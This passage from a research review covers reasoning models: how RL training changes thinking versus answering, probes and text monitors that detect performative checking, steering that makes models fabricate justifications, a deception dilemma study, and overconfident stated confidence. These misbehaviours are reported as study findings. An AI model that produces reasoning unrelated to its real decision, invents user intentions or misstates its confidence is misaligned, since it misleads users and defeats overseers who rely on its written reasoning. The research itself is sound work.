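Qwen3-1.7B had a reward of 0.1842 before training. When the trained model did the thinking and the untrained model wrote the answer, the reward rose by 0.0007. When the roles were swapped, it rose by 0.0306. The model had learned to write higher-scoring answers, but its thinking was hardly more useful than before. The table shows the percentage changes in reward for this model and two other small models.

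| Model | New thinking, old answering | Old thinking, new answering | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.4% | +16.6% | +18.5% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | +6.9% | +19.3% | +29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +11.4% | +15.8% | +25.4% |

In the other two models, the thinking did become more useful, but the answering improved more. These results come from training with a reward model on general questions, so they don't show how RLVR on mathematics affects thinking in other subjects.

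The contrast with mathematics is also weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. After they trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, combining the trained model's thinking with the original model's answering raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and the reverse combination raised it by 7.45. The two changes helped about equally, although Li and colleagues describe the thinking as decisive. One possible reason is that the model learned to finish its calculations in the answer, because its thinking was limited to about 2,000 tokens during training.

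Their remedy, START, trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model still writes a complete response and receives a reward for the answer, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the thinking tokens. The second stage trains the thinking and the answer together, as ordinary GRPO does.

On ExpertQA, this training made Qwen3-1.7B's thinking somewhat more useful. When paired with the old answering, the new thinking earned a reward of 0.1876, compared with 0.1849 for thinking from ordinary training. The final model earned 0.2201, compared with 0.2182 for the ordinarily trained model, and its responses won 59% of direct comparisons between the two.

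START doesn't fully separate thinking from answering, because the same network writes both. The first stage trained only the thinking tokens, but it also changed how the model wrote its answers. After that stage, combining the trained model's thinking with the original model's answering produced a gain of 0.0046, while the reverse combination produced a slightly larger gain of 0.0055.

The new traces show that the reward favoured planning for a reader. The model considered who the user was or what they wanted in 55% of traces after ordinary training and 90% with START, and it planned the form of the response in 61% and 92%. When asked about the rights of an accused person, for example, it planned to list each right with its legal basis and to keep the language accessible to a student. Such planning could improve a response without any checking. Li and colleagues didn't count checks in the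 traces, so it is unclear whether the model checked its work any more than before.

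## Measurements inside the model: real and performative checking

A model that has already settled on its answer can still write "wait, let me check" and go over its reasons again. This performative checking reads like real checking but has no effect on the answer. To recognise it, researchers need to know when the model settled on its answer.

### Three ways to find out when a model has settled

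Suppose a model works through a multiple-choice question with options A to D and answers B. Researchers have three ways to look for that answer at earlier points in the reasoning.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final choice from its activations so far. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes for each token it reads or writes. Researchers train the probe on activations saved from many traces, along with the option the model chose at the end of each. On a new trace, the probe gives a probability for each option at every step.

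Another method is forced answering. Researchers cut the trace off at some step, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and record which option the model picks. This needs no training, but it interrupts the model, which ordinary use does not.

The last is a text monitor, a second language model that reads only what the first model has written so far and identifies which option, if any, the first model seems likely to choose.

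If the probe and the forced answer both point to B long before the monitor can, the question still appeared open in the text when the model already strongly favoured B. All three methods predict the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. An early reading alone also can't show whether the model had settled on its answer or only had a leaning that later reasoning could have overturned.

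### Recall questions and harder ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall across 57 subjects, and science questions from GPQA Diamond, which usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer often matched the model's final choice from the start of the trace, while the monitor became as accurate only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

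To put a number on this, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, smoothed the curves and compared their slopes:

performativity rate = average over the trace of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%. If the monitor's curve is steeper throughout, the rate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The text greatly improved the monitor's accuracy by adding information that the probe could already detect inside the model. A rate near zero means both accuracies rose at about the same pace. The table shows the results, with the same calculation for forced answers.

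| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning looks largely performative on MMLU and hardly at all on the harder GPQA questions. The difference is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on GPQA was still about half its rate on MMLU.

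The rate would miss a constant lag in the text. If the monitor trailed the probe by the same amount throughout, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero. The monitor was also instructed to give no prediction when in doubt, which would make it late on any questions. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't easily explain why R1's rates differ so much.

Difficulty seems to matter as much as the type of question. When Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on R1's traces, the probe was less accurate early in the trace. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A strong model can therefore reason performatively on a question that a weak model needs real reasoning to answer, so newer models may do the same on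 questions that R1 had to work out.

Real and performative reasoning can also appear in the same trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer at each step. They often found that the model switched suddenly from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before the end, and that later steps left the probability unchanged. Boppana and colleagues' results are consistent with this on GPQA too. When they stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, it kept 97% of its GPQA accuracy and wrote half as many tokens. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and reduced tokens by 68%. The lost 3% roughly measures how much the remaining text had contributed.

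### Whether moments of doubt are real

Even when long stretches of reasoning are unnecessary, some of the "waits" inside them may reflect real checking. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark each step where R1 backtracked, had an "aha" realisation or reconsidered something. They then compared the MMLU traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end (215 of 522) with the rest. These turning points occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in the confident traces and 4.5 times in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

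According to the abstract, turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's internal belief, but a twofold difference is weaker than that. Together with the overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps, R1's figures imply that about 15% of its turning points came from traces in which the probe was confident throughout. For GPT-OSS, the share is about 10%. The comparison group also includes traces in which the model was less confident but had no large shift in belief. Still, the great majority of turning points appeared in traces where the model was unsure at some stage. This is good evidence that these phrases usually accompany real uncertainty, even on questions where much of the reasoning is performative.

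Two of R1's MMLU traces show the difference between performative and real checking. In the first, R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90% from the first step. In the second, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe both switched to another answer.

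The timing of turning points within a trace is less clear. A "wait" should come soon after the probe shifts if it reflects a change of belief, and just before if it causes one. Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of any shift of at least 20 percentage points. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this was not true on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the pattern reversed between the two question sets, and the results changed with the size of the window and of the shift. A turning point is therefore better evidence about the response as a whole than about the moment when it appears.

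Uncertainty is also different from error, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer or doubt a correct one. To calculate the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, researchers would have to compare turning points after wrong steps with those after right ones, as Kou and colleagues did by planting arithmetic mistakes.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Reasoning models also decide what to do, for example whether to call a tool such as a weather service or answer directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision from activations just before the first reasoning token. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Given a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call and another that did not, the probe scored the first higher over 90% of the time in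 all four combinations of model and request set, and over 95% of the time in three of them.

The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. Their predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time, so the decision was usually, though not always, predictable in advance.

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers altered it with a technique called steering. They averaged the activations for requests that led to a tool call, subtracted the average for requests that did not, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call changed 62 of 100 decisions on one set of requests and 53 on the other, while steering it away changed 49 and 26. In GLM-Z1-9B, steering changed between 11 and 79. Steering with a direction taken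 from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

Under steering, the reasoning often included made-up support for the altered decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it noted the same mismatch but then wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song" and concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. On the first set of requests, they agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call. In 53 of these, the new reasoning had made up support for the call, such as an intention the user had never expressed.

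This shows that a model can fluently justify a decision that its written reasoning didn't produce. It is weaker evidence about ordinary traces, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the steering affected both the text and the decision. Steering may also work less well in other models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in reading one reasoning model's final answer in advance, but little success in changing it.

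### A shared direction for reflection

If self-checking is a general skill, the same internal process might support it in different subjects. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for such a process in two small models that had learned from R1's traces. They averaged the activations at tokens just before "wait", and separately at identical tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection followed. The difference between the two averages gave a "reflection direction". Strengthening the activations along this direction increased reflection, and weakening them reduced it.

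The directions extracted from GPQA science questions and from MATH500 mathematics problems were very similar, and the GPQA direction also worked on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | MATH500 direction strengthened | GPQA direction strengthened | GPQA direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) | 86.4% (7,781) | 82.6% (3,684) |
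| 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) | 93.0% (6,007) | 91.0% (2,992) |

The effect on length clearly carried over from science to mathematics. The effect on accuracy is less certain, since the larger model wrote about two-thirds more text but gained only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error of its baseline score.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models have a single representation of reflection that works across tasks. Their experiment supports this for two subjects, but both have questions with definite answers, and many GPQA questions involve calculation. The direction also comes from the moments before the word "wait", so it may represent a readiness to pause and write something reflective, whether or not anything is wrong. The researchers point out that it differs from the model's internal code for the word itself, which makes it less likely that the direction reflects only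 the word. But a general habit of writing in a checking style would also produce a shared direction, so the finding doesn't show whether the skill of checking carries over or only the style.

A stronger test would measure whether the activations move along the reflection direction more often after advice with a planted flaw than after sound advice.

### Training against text written after the answer

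Developers can also use a probe to discourage performative reasoning during training. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) make a model answer after every step of its reasoning traces. The commitment point is the first step at which this forced answer is correct, and they label every step after it performative. They train a probe to recognise performative steps from the model's activations. In otherwise standard GRPO training, a response then gets no reward if its average probe score is too high, even when its answer is right. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't lower its score just by changing its own activations.

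The tests covered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On programming problems, the share of responses that the probe classed as performative fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. In tool use, the share of performative planning blocks fell from 52.7% to 46.8%. Performative responses were already rare elsewhere, falling from three to none on 500 school mathematics problems and from eight to four on 500 MMLU questions. These low counts are compatible with the findings about R1, since the models were much smaller and the measure counts only responses that the probe scores above 0.9.

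A probe's scores are poor evidence of whether training worked if the probe was used in that training, so Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 check 100 programming responses from each model without seeing the scores. It classified 49 as free of performative reasoning after ordinary training and 73 after theirs. Penalising length alone raised the performative share to 37.4%. With their training, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% in school mathematics and stayed the same on MMLU, but in programming the final model solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training.

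The method preserves corrections, because a model that first gives a wrong answer hasn't yet reached the commitment point. In one mathematics problem, a model answered 1,200 and then corrected it to 200, and only the text after the correction counted as performative. But the label depends on the reference answer, which the model isn't given. If the model recalculated 200 by an independent method, that check would count as performative under Parekh and Goyal's definition, just as an empty repetition would, so the training could remove useful confirmatory checks.

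Open-ended requests have no correct answer to define the commitment point. Parekh and Goyal leave such requests to future work and warn that a badly chosen target could filter out useful expressions of uncertainty, or refusals. This would be a serious risk for ethical advice, where the user may need to know about a doubt even if it doesn't change the verdict.

### Questions without a short list of answers

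Most of these measurements rely on a short list of possible answers, such as four options or a choice between calling a tool and not calling one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make this condition explicit. For a yes-or-no question, they add up the probabilities the model gives to different ways of answering yes and of answering no, and compare the logarithms:

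δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, and keeps favouring that answer until it appears. On simple arithmetic questions, a small Qwen model committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer appeared, sometimes when the answer was wrong. They stress that δ measures a preference between the listed answers, not an unrestricted belief.

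The example of the friend's expense claims shows why the restriction matters. If the model was going to answer "talk to him first", forcing it to choose between "report him" and "don't report him" after every sentence would record a choice between two answers it wasn't going to give.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with a request for practical advice. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo used another language model, trained to answer questions about a model's activations, to identify Qwen3-8B's answer. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to answer "walk" or "drive", it correctly chose "walk" in 11 of 16 cases, even though the activations came from the words that gave the answer. When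 asked what the answer would be without being given the two options, it was correct in only 2 of 16.

When the question named both options, the reader also found "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six responses that recommended driving, so longer reasoning may occasionally have reversed an early leaning towards walking. The experiment is small, and its question has a right answer, but it suggests that current tools have trouble reading an answer unless someone specifies what to look for.

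Researchers can partly do without the list by comparing answers by meaning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced answers after each sentence in several kinds of task, including writing a search query. They counted two queries as the same answer if a program that turns text into vectors rated them as nearly identical. Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of cases. This kind of comparison works for a line of text, but it would be much harder to apply to advice, because "Report him now" and "report him if he doesn't stop" are worded similarly but give the user very different instructions.

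Forecasts are closer to the questions at issue here, because the model has no way to check them when it answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by RLVR to predict real events in a few words of free text. When forced to answer before any reasoning, the models mostly gave the same forecasts as they did after reasoning, so early settling isn't limited to questions of recall. Skipping the reasoning when the forced answers agreed closely enough with one another saved 30% to 47% of all tokens with no loss of accuracy. Reasoning still made the forecasts slightly more accurate overall.

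The closest study of moral choices is *Think Before You Lie* (2026), by Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a pay rise. The model must choose between the honest and the deceptive option. Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and reasoning made them more honest. In reasoning traces where the final choice differed from the immediate one, the researchers also forced an answer after every sentence. The forced answer sometimes switched back and forth, and the models stayed with the deceptive option for shorter stretches than with the honest one. On these dilemmas, at least, the models had not made a final choice before they began to reason.

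Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the text explain the change. They gave another model traces that stopped just before revealing the decision, half of which led to honesty and half to deception. It identified about 97% of the honest traces but only 53% of the deceptive ones, a figure the researchers describe as no better than chance. However, it mistook only about 3% of the honest traces for deceptive ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. It missed many deceptive choices, but the text still contained a good deal of information about what the first model would decide.

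### Whether facts and ethics resemble MMLU or GPQA

None of these studies measured the performativity rate when a model recalls facts without a list of options or gives open-ended ethical advice. What follows is inferred from the evidence above.

Questions about well-known facts should resemble MMLU questions. Recalling the capital of Australia takes little reasoning. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), researchers could read "Canberra" inside a small model as it processed the question mark, before it had written any reasoning. Checking such an answer at length is likely to be performative.

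Questions about obscure facts probably resemble neither set. When a model is guessing, as GPT-5 often was on SimpleQA, a probe may find no stable answer, and a "wait" may express real doubt. But unlike a GPQA question, these questions give the model nothing to reason from, so its answer would probably keep changing without getting better.

Ethical questions may split similarly. On a familiar question, such as whether to take credit for a colleague's work, a model probably has a strong leaning from its training, and most of its reasoning may only defend that leaning. Where considerations conflict, as in the case of the friend's expenses, the written reasoning could affect the verdict, as it sometimes did in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas. The lack of a fixed list of options also suggests that the reasoning could matter. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that turning a model's thinking off works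 less well as the range of possible answers widens, perhaps because composing an answer takes more intermediate work than choosing one.

Reasoning can still matter after the verdict is settled. A model may lean towards reporting the friend from the first word, then use the rest of the trace to work out whether the user should speak to him first, what evidence the user needs and how sure to sound. A probe that detects only "report" or "don't report" would class all of this reasoning as performative, although it could produce the most useful part of the advice.

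A model that keeps changing its verdict isn't necessarily checking well either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "but wait" passages of the reasoning model QwQ-32B as performative because its moral verdicts still varied with details such as the order of the possible responses. This problem differs from continuing to reason after settling on an answer, since an unstable verdict suggests that the model never settled on one. On GPQA, the answers became more accurate as the reasoning went on, so researchers could tell that the changes were improvements. On an ethical question, a probe can show that the reasoning changed the verdict, but judging whether the change was an improvement requires a moral standard from outside the model.

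## Stated confidence on factual questions

Even when a check leaves an answer unchanged, it can justify more confidence in that answer, but this helps users only if the model reports its confidence honestly. Researchers test this on trivia and similar questions by prompting the model for an answer and a confidence level, then comparing the stated confidence with how often its answers are correct.

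### Three measures

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average of the two gaps here, is 0.15.

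The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model in the example scores 0.285, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score on any set of questions by always stating 50%.

A model can also have a low ECE when its stated confidence is useless for picking out doubtful answers. If the model had stated 60% for all 20 answers, for example, its ECE would have been zero. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model in the example also scores 0.5, because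 its 90% answers were right no more often than its 60% answers. If it had stated 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, its AUROC would have been 1, but its ECE would have been 0.38.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The strongest evidence that something useful carries over to factual questions comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on all three measures in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (Their full results contain a fourth exception, since one reasoning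 model had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.)

Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mostly test recall, where reasoning adds little accuracy. The table shows three pairs of models, with the ordinary model first in each.

| Model | TriviaQA: right | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
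| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

R1-Distill answered only about one percentage point more of the trivia questions correctly than Qwen2.5, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was a third as large. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but still better calibrated. Better accuracy therefore does not fully explain the better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers, while R1-Distill used a wider range.

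The comparison doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the difference, because the models in each pair differ in other ways too. R1-Distill, for example, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces and did not go through RLVR itself.

### What the doubts in the trace contribute

Yoon and colleagues also tracked how confidence changes within a trace. Asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever they cut the trace off. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. These checks changed the model's stated confidence but not its answer, so counting corrected answers would show no benefit from them.

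The researchers tested which parts of the trace matter by removing one kind of content at a time, then asking R1-Distill to state its confidence after reading the edited trace. In one version, they cut the final passage, where the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed all exploring and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

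| Trace | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No exploring or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace at all | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the exploring and backtracking from the trace hurt the model's confidence estimates the most. Accuracy stayed the same, but the ECE nearly quadrupled, and confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Some increase in confidence was to be expected, because a trace that contains only supporting steps looks more convincing to any reader. But confidence was more accurate when the trace included the exploring and backtracking, so those steps must have contained some information about whether the answer was right.

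Without the hedging phrases, the model became overconfident and almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%. Its AUROC went up, because the 95% answers were mostly right and the 65% answers mostly wrong. The hedges therefore helped set the level of confidence more than they helped identify the doubtful answers.

Ordinary models can get much of the same benefit without further training. Yoon and colleagues showed three of them examples of R1-Distill's traces on three trivia questions and asked them to reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching GLM-Z1's. Qwen2.5's fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE-3.5's from 0.118 to 0.096, and all three AUROCs rose. The starting figures come from a two-step prompt that mostly worked less well for these models than the original prompt, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary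 models already have usable information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Reasoning training may mainly teach them to write in a way that uses this information.

### Limits of the improvement

Despite that habit, three of the reasoning models, including R1-Distill and GLM-Z1, rarely assessed their confidence even though the prompt told them to, so the researchers inserted a sentence that started the assessment for them. They read 100 of R1-Distill's traces up to that sentence, and only four contained any explicit reasoning about confidence.

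Discrimination also stayed weak on hard questions outside mathematics. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, R1-Distill had an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.522 for Qwen2.5. EXAONE-Deep had 0.542, below the 0.567 of its ordinary counterpart. The ECE fell in both pairs, but with AUROCs this close to 0.5, the models had mostly become less overconfident overall and were still poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. R1-Distill's Brier score of 0.305 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

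The size of the gain in calibration depends on how the researchers ask for confidence. When they let the models choose any number instead of one of ten labelled levels, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, almost as high as Qwen2.5's 0.195. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 became clearly worse calibrated than GLM-4, with an ECE of 0.306 compared with 0.217. Although the reasoning models' stated confidence mostly stopped matching their accuracy, it still distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the other models' did. In all three pairs in the first table, the reasoning model's AUROC was higher on both datasets, by 0.05 to 0.15.

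When the researchers made the model think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of a trace, its calibration did not necessarily improve either.

### Does RLVR itself raise overconfidence?

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two of the same models on much harder factual questions and got the opposite result. On the questions that both models answered, they got about 17% right, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.640, compared with 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a pair with 14 billion parameters, the reasoning model was also worse, at 0.692 compared with 0.598. But DeepSeek-R1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.317, compared with 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. R1 was also 7 points more accurate, which explains less than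 half of the difference in ECE.

The errors are high because the questions are hard. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill seldom stated a confidence below 55%. This causes little error on trivia questions, where it gets 73% right, but a large error on questions where it gets only 17% right. Difficulty doesn't explain why R1-Distill did worse than Qwen2.5, though the format in which confidence was stated may have contributed.

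Comparing a model before and after RLVR gives a cleaner test. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five other question sets, including trivia, science and common sense. Its accuracy on these sets rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.45 to 0.49. They trained another copy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. On six other sets, this copy got 53.9% of answers right, with an ECE of 0.46, a Brier score of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

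*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift in Qwen3-8B, trained using GRPO with thinking mode off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and became nearly the same for every answer. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Ordinary RLVR does not score stated confidence, and, as the theory of guessing predicts, it gives a model no incentive to express doubt. Tu and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's outputs. A model that gives the same answer every time has less evidence of uncertainty on which to base its stated confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

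The length of the reasoning probably explains why RLVR can raise overconfidence even though reasoning models are often better calibrated. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA-trained model wrote an average of only 142 tokens per answer outside its training set, which leaves little room for the detours that helped R1-Distill. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also reports that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning, and that reasoning training can make small models worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge. So the reward for right answers probably raises confidence, while a long trace that considers alternatives can lower it again. Nobody has yet separated the two effects in one large model.

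### The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model may overstate its confidence because it has no better information about whether its answer is right, or because it doesn't use the information it has. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) tests these explanations on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The models answered each question ten times and stated a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers also trained a probe that used the model's activations just before it gave an answer to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA questions, then also applied it to three other question sets. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

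| Question set | Right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence varied little with the difficulty of the questions. It averaged roughly 90% on TriviaQA and still more than 70% on SimpleQA-Verified, where the model got about one answer in 15 right. When asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, the model answered York instead of Glasgow and stated 85% confidence, while the probe gave 66%. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, it stated close to 90% for almost every answer.

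The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 10,000 questions with known answers, while the model had no such training in stating its confidence. But Xi and colleagues also used TriviaQA answers to rescale the model's stated confidence. The rescaled numbers had an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but averaged 0.274 on the other three sets, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The activations therefore contained information about the difficulty of new questions that the stated numbers lacked. SimpleQA-Verified is weaker evidence for this, because always stating 0% there would have given an ECE of only 0.066.

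The probe could identify which questions the model could answer, but it was much worse at choosing between different answers to the same question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as picking the most common one. This resembles GPT-5's results on SimpleQA, where comparing two attempts helped to identify doubtful answers but seldom supplied a better one. It also shows why the measures need to be read separately. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models, and Xi and colleagues report that calibration and discrimination were almost unrelated across them.

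### Teaching a model to state what the probe reads

Xi and colleagues then collected Qwen3-14B's traces on trivia questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and discarded traces whose wording no longer fitted the number. Fine-tuning the pretrained version of the model on the remaining traces lowered its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average on the other three sets. The same training with the original confidence numbers lowered the average on those three sets only to 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement there came from using the probe's estimates.

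Labelling each trace with the model's success rate on that question worked less well, with an average ECE of 0.227 on the other sets, even though the success rate was a more accurate estimate for the training questions. Xi and colleagues think the probe's labels were easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's activations, while some of the variation in the success rates could only be memorised.

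The probe still missed some errors in which the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the researchers ordered the options. It gave these answers an average confidence of 67%, and every other source of confidence they tried was also high. If a model has learned something false and has no conflicting memory, there is no sign of doubt for the probe to detect. On mathematics problems, unlike trivia, the probe's probabilities were also inaccurate, although it still ranked answers usefully.

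Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts that its answer is right or that it will choose to submit that answer. As Xi and colleagues summarise the result, stated confidence predicted the choice far better than the correctness, including in reasoning models. On this account, a stated confidence of 90% is better read as a sign that the model will submit the answer than as a 90% chance that the answer is right. Even so, stated confidence doesn't consistently match what models do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often placed bets that contradicted their stated confidence. They also failed to use a search tool when they had reported low confidence, and defended low-confidence answers against a user's objections while giving up high-confidence ones.

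### Why a Brier term rewards honesty

A developer can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier term from the usual reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

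p·(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

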